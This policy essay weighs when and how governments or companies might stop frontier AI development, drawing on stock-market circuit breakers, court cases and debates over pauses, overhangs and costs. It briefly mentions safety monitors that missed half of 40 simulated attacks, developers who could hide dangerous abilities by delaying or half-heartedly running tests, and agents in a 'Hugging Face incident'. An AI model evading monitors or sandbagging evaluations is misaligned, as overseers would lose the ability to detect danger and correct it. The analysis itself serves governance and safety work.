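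A stop averts nothing if nobody obeys it, and each needless stop makes people less likely to obey the next. This damage to credibility is part of C, so it raises the threshold for stopping. If each needless stop cut the chance of compliance by a fifth, three of them would reduce it to about half its original level.

People tolerate frequent false fire alarms because leaving a building takes only a few minutes. A circuit breaker could likewise start with a small step, such as pausing one training run for two weeks while a second team repeats the test. A false alarm would then do little harm, so weaker evidence would be enough to act on. A worldwide chip embargo would be far more disruptive and needs much stronger evidence, but it also has to start much earlier, when less evidence is likely to be available.

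### Who has to prove what?

When the evidence is unclear, whoever has the burden of proof usually loses. Development therefore continues through the uncertainty described above if the government must show that a model is dangerous, but stops if the developer must show that it is safe.

METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report, for example, criticised the staff survey and objected that the company had overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up the research before fully automating it. Neither the review nor the report established whether the models were dangerous.

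The best argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they have the evidence, and outsiders can't examine an unreleased model without permission. If a company could proceed until someone proved it wrong, it would have a reason to withhold that evidence. Requiring it to convince an auditor first gives it a strong reason to be open.

The opposing argument is that nobody can prove a model isn't dangerous, particularly with tests that only show the minimum it can do, so a strict enough auditor could block every model indefinitely. IFP says that governments shouldn't decide lightly to slow AI, because doing so could delay new medicines and economic growth. It also worries that a frightened public will demand badly designed measures, such as a ban on new data centres, if governments have prepared nothing better.

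The standard of proof matters as much as who has the burden of proof. Civil courts commonly require a claim to be more than 50% likely to be true. In the example, the probability given the warning sign is 27%, so a judge applying that standard would refuse to order a stop. The judge would refuse even if failing to stop when necessary did 19 times as much harm as stopping needlessly, which would justify a stop at any probability above 5%. A law that requires the government to prove an imminent catastrophe in court, as Anthropic's draft bill would, is therefore likely to block many stops that are worth making.

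One compromise is to make the government justify interfering until a warning sign appears, and then make the developer justify continuing. This keeps ordinary models out of a long approval process and still works when the evidence of danger is incomplete. But a great deal of money would then depend on whether the sign had appeared, so a company whose models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before would have a strong incentive to insist that the threshold was 2.

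## Should a stop be automatic or a matter of judgement, and who should decide?

An automatic stop takes effect as soon as a measurement crosses a set level, while a discretionary stop takes effect only when someone decides to impose it. An automatic stop is faster and harder for a government to aim at one company, but it covers only the dangers its designers thought of. Stock exchanges have used automatic stops since 1988, so their experience is the best evidence available.

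### How stock exchanges stop trading

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell 22.6%. An official inquiry found that parts of the market had stopped working even without a planned halt, and that it would be far better to design halts in advance. Under the current rule, all American share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7%, and for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day.

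The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On 16 March it did so one second after the market opened. Computers halted more than 9,000 shares and funds each time, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The Chicago exchange that trades futures on the index had to stop them by hand, which took about a minute longer, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

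The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market, but its members were exchanges and their industry advisers, so the exchanges were judging their own rule. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports that Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious signs before the halts that the market had stopped working and thought it would probably have been fine without them.

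The exchanges needed several attempts to find these levels. They first set the threshold at a drop of 250 points in the Dow, which was 12% in 1988, but 250 points became a smaller percentage as the index rose. Even after they raised the threshold to 350 points, a fall of only 4.5% tripped it in October 1997. They then switched to percentages, starting at 10%, but the "flash crash" of May 2010 took the Dow down about 9% and back within minutes without tripping the circuit breaker. Compute thresholds for AI go out of date in a similar way.

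China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From the start of January 2016, a 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7% fall ended it for the day. The market fell 7% on 4 January and again on 7 January, the second time within a minute of trading resuming, according to the German broadcaster DW. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. According to Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016), the regulator's spokesman said the breaker wasn't the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good. Analysts thought the two thresholds were too low and too close together, which could leave traders only minutes to sell after the first halt.

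### Why traders rush towards a threshold

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains the rush with a mathematical model. An investor fears being stuck with shares and unable to react to news while the market is closed. As prices approach the threshold, a closure becomes more likely, so the investor will accept a lower price to get out first. That sale pushes the market closer to the threshold and gives the next investor more reason to sell. Traders call this the magnet effect.

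The team then checked the model against trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Prices swung more, trading increased and further falls became more likely when the market was closer to the threshold, much as the model predicted.

The MWCB Working Group found no evidence of a magnet effect at the 7% or 13% thresholds. On all four days when trading halted in March 2020, the index fell further after the halt, but its fall never reached 13%. That is weak evidence against a magnet effect, because it shows where prices ended up but very little about how traders behaved as the index neared 7%. Researchers disagree about China too. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the halts made prices more volatile and slower to adjust to news, while other researchers found no magnet effect between China's two thresholds.

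### What carries over to AI

No AI developer has yet faced an automatic stop, so nobody knows how developers would react to one. The response to chip controls suggests that they would behave rather like traders. Buyers in China stockpiled chip-making equipment before controls took effect, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the limits on sales to China.

A developer might hurry to finish a training run before a limit takes effect. Suppose a company is 40 days into a 90-day run when the government announces a limit that starts in 30 days. The run needs 50 more days at its current pace, so the company can finish in time by using 50 ÷ 30, or about 1.7 times, as many chips. It would probably also be tempted to shorten its safety checks. A limit that covers unfinished runs from the day of the announcement removes most of this incentive.

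A developer might also stay just under the threshold. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, the developer can train with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP and improve the model further by letting it compute for longer when it answers. That would still slow the developer down a little.

A more serious problem is that an AI company can avoid revealing a dangerous ability by delaying a test or making a half-hearted attempt at it, whereas traders can't stop anyone from calculating the S&P 500. Outsiders should therefore run the tests on a fixed schedule, and the rule should treat a missing result as a failure.

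Requirements that tighten in several small steps would probably reduce all three problems, because a company would lose less by crossing any one line.

The comparison with stock exchanges breaks down because AI progress is harder and slower to measure than share prices. Everyone can see the S&P 500, which updates every second. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how much the company's progress had sped up, and the result was still uncertain. Exchanges also had decades of daily prices to help them choose how large a fall should halt trading. Since 1962 the index has fallen 7% or more within a day only 16 times.

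Even an automatic stop to AI development needs a person to decide when it ends, because a model that has crossed a capability threshold stays above it. On a stock exchange, trading usually resumes 15 minutes after an automatic halt without anybody having to declare the danger over, and each day starts with a new reference price.

Automatic rules therefore suit short first steps, such as suspending one training run for a few days. OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" inside the company, according to Axios. Such procedures depend on monitoring to detect the issues. When Anthropic tested its monitors ten times against each of 40 simulated attacks, they missed half of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight every time.

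Exchanges have automatic rules for halting trading, but they and their regulators can also suspend it at their own discretion in an emergency, as the law firm Sidley (2020) explains. American share trading stopped for four days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, though no index had crossed a threshold. AI governance could copy the exchanges' rehearsals more easily than their thresholds. The American exchanges hold four practice halts a year, and each exchange must take part in at least two.

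### Who should hold the decision?

| Decider | Speed | Knowledge of the model | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | Hours | The best, if managers are open with it | Mainly to shareholders |
| Embedded evaluators | Hours to days | Nearly as good, but at one company | To their own organisation |
| Specialist agency | Days | Good, if it has access and expert staff | To ministers, legislators and courts |
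| President | Hours | Whatever advisers provide | To voters and courts, afterwards |
| Court | Weeks to months | What the two sides present | Published reasons, and appeal to a higher court |
| International body | Probably months | What governments choose to share | To member states |

A company can act on its own evidence without asking anyone, but it loses the most money by stopping. Its board may be less powerful than it seems. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

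Embedded evaluators have no sales to lose, and they could be the first outsiders to see a danger. But nobody elected them, and at present they work at a company's invitation. An evaluator who stopped a billion-dollar training run might not be invited back, so the law would have to guarantee evaluators access before they could freely use a power to stop one.

A specialist agency can compare companies and answer to the public, but its expertise doesn't guarantee that it will act quickly. A second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, and China's aviation regulator grounded the model the next day. The American regulator, which had certified the plane, waited until 13 March.

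A president can act at once and give orders to every department, which is useful in an emergency but dangerous if the president acts on a grudge. Courts can catch that kind of abuse, but they are less suited to ordering a stop themselves because they must wait for someone to bring a case and then hear both sides.

Only an international body could stop rivals in different countries at the same time. But when the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency in January 2020, it could not enforce a common response. Sweden relied largely on voluntary measures, while China imposed strict quarantines. Wilkinson and colleagues also expect international forums to be too slow for an AI emergency.

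Their Chatham House paper instead proposes a leading role for AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models. Many institutes already have agreements with the leading companies, but the institutes mostly advise and do research. The paper recommends giving them formal duties in a crisis, the money to carry them out, and staff close to political leaders. It also recommends that governments prepare contingency powers, which would let officials demand data quickly, impose temporary restrictions and contact other governments as soon as AI met a trigger condition.

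Under this plan, the law grants the power automatically, and people still choose how to use it. This is a good combination because officials wouldn't lose the first week arguing about whether they had authority. Governments would still have to choose the conditions and name someone to certify that AI had met them. Testing would also have to become compulsory, because companies share unreleased models with Britain's institute voluntarily and might share less with an institute that could shut them down.

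### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

A government that has the power to stop AI companies can use it against a critic or to help a rival it prefers. The US government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 shows how courts might respond. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses.

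On 24 February the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military.

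None of this stopped Anthropic from training models. But it was a sudden order against an AI company on national security grounds, and two courts reached opposite results.

| Question | California district court, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Did the law cover Anthropic's conduct? | No, under a narrower law on defence purchasing | Yes, under a broader law from 2018 |
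| Was the government punishing criticism? | Yes | No, it was reacting to a refused contract term |
| Could it act before hearing the company? | No, because it had shown no urgency | Yes, because the company could respond afterwards |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government's entire justification for its three actions was a four-page memo written after two of them. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

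The appeals court upheld Anthropic's label by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the company might have noble intentions but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deliberate sabotage, and warned that the company replacing Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

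The two courts disagreed more sharply about the government's motive and whether it could act before a hearing than about the law's wording. Despite their different results, the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Anyone drafting a power to stop AI should therefore define the danger tightly, because judges may apply a loose definition to a company that has done nothing sinister.

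The case also shows how long a disputed order can last. Anthropic challenged both labels on 9 March. The California court granted temporary relief from one label 17 days later, but the appeals court refused in April to suspend the other. It gave more weight to military needs during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Its final ruling took more than six months, even on an expedited schedule. Such deference to military needs would help an emergency stop survive a lawsuit, whether the stop was justified or abusive.

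In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who supports the Pentagon, disagreed with Lin's decision but accepted that invoking national security must not end judicial review.

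### Making the power harder to abuse

An automatic trigger is a safeguard because it gives officials less freedom to choose which developer to stop. If the threshold applies to every developer, a president who wants to punish one developer for its criticism has to stop its competitors too.

Time limits reduce the damage a bad order can do, but under the FRONTIER Act the secretary who issued a provisional order could follow it with a final one. Requiring someone else to approve the final order would be safer.

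Governments should also have to publish their reasons when they order a stop, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. That would at least prevent them from writing the justification afterwards. Courts have to review the order quickly. A court could hear the case within two weeks while the stop stayed in force, and could have its own technical advisers so that the judge didn't have to rely on the company's experts or the government's.

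Requiring more than one key-holder to approve a stop makes abuse less likely, but it also makes a justified stop harder to order. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of two independent officials would approve a justified stop 80% of the time and an abusive one 10% of the time. Requiring both to approve would reduce the chance of an abusive stop being ordered from 10% to 1%, but it would also reduce the chance of a justified one being ordered from 80% to 64%.

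| Rule | Chance that a justified stop goes ahead | Chance that an abusive stop goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One named official decides | 80% | 10% |
| Either official can order it | 96% | 19% |
| Both must agree | 64% | 1% |

A sensible compromise is to let either official order a three-day stop and require both to extend it. A wrongful three-day stop would do a company little lasting harm, and the first official would have time to show the second the evidence. The hypothetical centralised AI project described earlier has a similar rule. But the officials have to be independent, because requiring a second official's agreement adds very little protection if the same president can dismiss both.

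## Would a stop make the world safer, and how would it end?

A stop can only reduce the danger from AI if something improves before development starts again. The argument for a stop is that each generation of AI needs safety work before anyone builds the next, and a race may not leave enough time for it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith says that anyone who accepts this but rules out a stop is in effect planning for humanity to die whenever survival depends on one. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, and much of it is about how a stop could fail or do harm.

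### What would people do with the time?

On 3 September 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. His *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026) quoted messages from the agents in the Hugging Face incident and a description of them by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel objected, asking "Pause to do what?", according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). He thinks pausing now would make an AI takeover more likely. He would support a pause to ensure that the AI systems about to automate AI research were well monitored, behaved as intended and could make their successors do the same.

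One reply is that companies already have plenty to do with extra time. Amodei opposes a pause, but he calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong, so extra time should be useful however companies get it. The short delays of 2026 support this, since Anthropic used them to fix faulty training environments and security flaws. But these were ordinary repairs, and nobody knows whether many more of them would be enough to control an AI much cleverer than its makers. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview, Christiano expects better training methods to help with the next few generations of models, but he doesn't give any single current approach a better than even chance of controlling superintelligence.

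How long a stop would have to last depends on who does the safety research. Human specialists are few and slow, so Carlsmith hopes that AI systems will do most of it. A stop of a few years could then achieve a lot. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would first use the time to make some humans more intelligent. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to work out the biology, enhance people and then wait for them to do the research. Relying on AI is faster but harder to police, since a model that can do safety research can probably also help build a more capable model.

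Patel's preference for pausing later assumes that companies will still be able to, which Christiano doubts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as giving superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slows down. Christiano thinks that if a company built such a system and held it back for safety, there is a good chance that the system or the methods behind it would leak. He therefore wants the labs to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Securing these is probably the best answer to "Pause to do what?", because companies could start right away and outsiders could test the result by trying to break in.

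How urgent a stop is depends on forecasts of AI progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, who thinks it is too early to pause, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who wants a substantial slowdown. Erdil gives a roughly 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Even a 20% chance of this within about two years would justify a good deal of preparation, so the gap between their forecasts matters less than it seems.

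### Would careless developers catch up?

If only the careful developers stop, others will take the lead. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up a little over two years after the leader stopped, and a rival with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. These rivals could take longer because they would have less to copy, but automated research could speed them up.

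This is a good reason not to stop alone for long, but a much weaker reason not to stop together. In Carlsmith's example of two countries, the chance of human extinction is 50% if yours builds superintelligence first and 60% if the rival does. If the rival is racing, you are safer racing too. But suppose the risk is only 10% if both go slowly. Then, if the rival holds back, racing raises the risk to 50%, which hardly any advantage would justify. Each country does best by doing what the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and cooperation is easier in it than in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by racing whatever the other does.

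The example only works if both governments can check on each other and believe roughly those numbers, since a leader who thinks the risk is zero will race anyway.

Amodei also argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first. Carlsmith takes this seriously and thinks some safety advocates have been too unwilling to admit the trade-off. A perfect agreement would keep every country in its current position, but under a real one the US would probably lose some or all of its lead. MIRI replies that winning the race would not help, because the advanced models would end up with the power, whoever had built them. The two sides mostly disagree about how likely anyone is to control superintelligence, and a better verification system wouldn't settle that.

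### What builds up during a stop

A ban on training doesn't stop factories from making chips or researchers from having ideas. When the ban ends, developers can use all the saved-up chips and ideas at once. This backlog is known as an overhang. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, warned that a hardware overhang could make AI more dangerous. Patel pointed out in his reply to Sanders that computing infrastructure would keep accumulating during a halt.

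Suppose that the stock of chips and the efficiency of training methods both triple each year. After two years, each has grown 9-fold unless the stop prevents it:

| What stops for two years | Unused growth in chips | Unused better methods | Possible jump when the stop ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 9-fold | 9-fold | 81-fold |
| Training and chip production | None | 9-fold | 9-fold |
| Training, chip production and research on methods | None | None | None |
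| Chip production only | None | None, since developers use them as they appear | None |

After a stop on training alone, companies could make two years of normal progress in a single training run. They would also skip the models in between, whose failures might have taught them something. A stop on chip production leaves almost no backlog, because there are no extra chips and developers apply new methods to the ones they have. Chip factories would also need months to return to full output, so growth would resume gradually. But the backlog is smaller partly because this stop prevents less progress. In the example, effective compute still grows 9-fold while it lasts.

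The 81-fold jump is an upper limit, because companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train on them, and researchers can't fully test a new method without large training runs. Even so, restricting one step of development while the others continue may gain very little time. Lifland modelled a six-week delay in pre-training, like the one Anthropic announced in November, with other research continuing. In the model, dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only two to three days later, although he thinks the true effect would be slightly larger.

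Regulators could deal with an overhang by raising the limits slowly. If they let the largest permitted run triple every six months, an 81-fold overhang would take two years to use up.

### What would it cost?

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, mainly on data centres and what goes into them, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. Anthropic's securities filing in November disclosed about $895 billion in commitments, some of which probably overlap with the $3 trillion. That is about 13 years of revenue at the company's third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. Such plans make sense only if revenue keeps growing very fast, and a long stop would make that much harder.

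A stop could therefore cause a stock market crash. In October 2025 the economist Gita Gopinath estimated that a fall on the scale of the dot-com crash would cost American households about $20 trillion and foreign investors about $15 trillion. Her estimate is a year old and doesn't address how likely a stop would be to cause a crash.

*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post calling for a US–Chinese limit on new data-centre capacity, accepts that share prices would probably fall, but argues that a managed fall now is better than an unmanaged one later, when companies have borrowed more. Businesses are years away from making full use of current models, so revenue could catch up while spending fell. This is reasonable for a stop that leaves existing models in use, but not if governments switch off the data centres, because the companies would then have nothing to sell. Carrying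 on also has financial risks. Patel (2026), in *Dylan Patel*, expects total spending on AI infrastructure to pass $10 trillion by the end of the decade, and discusses whether the debt could raise interest rates enough to bankrupt countries that gain little from AI.

The harm from delayed medical treatments could be larger. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years. About 60 million people die each year. If treatments that would prevent even 5% of those deaths arrived a year later because of a one-year stop, 3 million people would die who could have lived longer. MIRI would let narrow AI systems for biology and medicine continue during a halt, which should reduce this harm. Carlsmith doubts that these systems can deliver as many of the benefits as their supporters hope.

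The philosopher Nick Bostrom weighed these costs against the danger in 2026, counting only the interests of people alive now. As Carlsmith explains the argument, waiting is worthwhile only as long as safety improves faster than people die of other causes. If safe superintelligence would prevent those deaths, the rule is roughly:

keep waiting while: fall in AI risk over the next year > yearly risk from other causes × chance that AI would be safe if built now

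Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence built today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that each year of research removes a quarter of the remaining risk. The best length of the stop then depends on which other risk counts:

- Bostrom puts the average person's risk of death at 2.5% a year, which justifies waiting 3 years.
- Carlsmith thinks that is too high and uses 0.75%, which justifies 7 years.
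- Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would count only the risk of a different catastrophe, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Carlsmith puts this at about 0.1% a year, which justifies 14 years.

All three figures support a stop of some length, but none supports waiting for certainty. If a year of research removed only a hundredth of the risk, the first two wouldn't justify waiting at all. How people would use the time, which is Patel's question, therefore matters more than the size of today's danger.

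### Permanent bans and secret projects

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, predicts that a pause would probably turn into an AI winter, a long period in which investors lose interest. On this view, recent progress depends on a rush of money, and once the momentum has gone it will be hard to restore. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this fear strange. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it.

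A ban meant to be temporary can end quickly or last for decades. In 1974 biologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following year they met at Asilomar in California and replaced the ban with safety rules matched to the danger of each experiment. In 1976 California banned new nuclear power stations until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently, and that ban was still in force in 2025. The biologists could write the safety rules themselves, but California had to wait for the federal government to find a way to dispose of waste that no state wanted on its land.

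A stop could also drive research into secrecy. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme for years. Carlsmith attributes this partly to the treaty's lack of effective verification.

At a public debate in November 2026, Hendrycks called for a pause in frontier training, and the brain-implant entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban would need "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026). That exaggerates what a ban on large training runs would need, since inspectors can monitor the chips and leave most people alone, but it is fair for a ban on research. Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to rule out all secret research "extremely scary", and worries that whoever enforced a worldwide stop would gain dangerous power. He thinks limits on compute alone could work for at least a few years,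 and that those years would be the most valuable for safety research.

### Who wants to stop

The people arguing about a stop often have different things in mind, and several of them would end it on very different terms.

| Who | What they want | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | An "off switch" first, then a worldwide halt | When the science is mature enough to build powerful AI safely |
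| Sanders | An immediate pause and a ban on superintelligence | The ban is permanent; he gives no end for the pause |
| Lifland | A pause in AI R&D, then negotiations with China | With high confidence in safety, or if China is determined to race |
| Christiano | A pause in work on better algorithms | When companies can protect their models and secrets |
| Amodei | Slower progress without a pause | Not applicable |
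| OpenAI | Shared limits on how capable AI may become | At each limit, when safeguards are good enough |
| Huang, Zuckerberg and the White House | No coordinated slowdown | Not applicable |

Tech Times UK reported that Sanders's bill would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. Few of the politicians who might have to carry out such a law openly supported him. In August, *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) found that likely Democratic presidential candidates were avoiding the question.

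Among the companies, pacing has much wider support than pausing. Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all backed Amodei's September proposal within days, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026). OpenAI went a little further when its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that countries should have compatible ways of deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported Lehane's statement and also that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown.

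Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known opponent. He wants companies to develop AI "as fast as we can" (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*), but not to release unsafe products (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). He puts the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) points out that weeks earlier he had said labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. Nvidia would lose more from a chip embargo than almost any other company, so his confidence isn't strong evidence. But he has influence. He agreed with Trump that the warnings are a hoax (PC Gamer, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying*), and Trump has repeatedly refused to slow down.

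### How would a stop end?

The simplest way to end a stop is to fix the date in advance, as with the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter. Nobody then has to judge whether the conditions for ending it have been met. But the stop ends whether or not AI has become any safer, and developers can spend the whole time preparing to resume. A fixed date suits a task of known length, such as installing better monitoring.

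The stop could instead end when developers prove a set level of safety to outside evaluators. Christiano's condition is fairly easy to test, because evaluators can hire skilled hackers to try to steal a model. Evaluators have no comparable test for whether a superintelligent AI would do what people want. Carlsmith warns against demanding something like a formal proof, because the world faces other risks while it waits. In the 14-year example, waiting stops being worthwhile when the remaining danger from AI falls to about 1 in 280. That would be a frightening risk for an aeroplane, but a stricter standard would increase the total risk.

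A third proposal requires wide agreement. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement, signed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and many others, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Requiring public support gives ordinary people a say, which most other proposals don't. But the statement doesn't specify who would decide when the conditions are met. Governments could poll a panel of scientists and hold referendums, but they would first have to agree on who counts as an expert and how large a majority is enough. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree even about the next two years, so a consensus on superintelligence could take decades.

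Carlsmith prefers to raise the limits in steps. Developers would build slightly more capable models, show that these met the safety standard, and only then get permission for the next step. Regulators could adjust the standard as they learned, or if unapproved projects were catching up. Raising the limits in steps would also release an overhang gradually. But somebody would have to make a difficult decision at every step, with companies pressing for approval.

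Within one country, an agency could make those decisions without building any AI itself, as the US aviation regulator certifies planes it doesn't make, but rival countries have no neutral judge. To get a new model approved, an American company might have to show its most valuable methods to evaluators from several countries, and the US government would assume some of those evaluators worked for China. Any leak could help the secret projects the stop was meant to prevent. Carlsmith thinks AI-assisted evaluation might reduce this problem but doesn't claim to have solved it. The country that was behind would also have a reason to keep saying the leader's next model wasn't safe enough.

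Carlsmith thinks plans with no way to restart are less likely to be adopted, and that is probably right. A government that would accept a two-year stop might refuse one that could last for twenty. Investors would have to treat an open-ended stop as possibly permanent, and researchers would start looking for other careers, which would make it harder to restart. Patel would support a pause with a clear purpose, and others probably would too. However, an emergency may not allow time to negotiate an ending before the stop begins, and a plain order to shut everything down is easier to explain.

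Any agreement also needs a rule for when the judges are deadlocked. If the limits lapse, as emergency orders would under the FRONTIER Act, developers only have to wait. If the limits stay, a single country with a veto can keep everyone stopped indefinitely, and MIRI's draft treaty would give both the US and China a veto. A possible compromise is to raise the limits by a small, fixed amount each year unless the judges vote to hold them.
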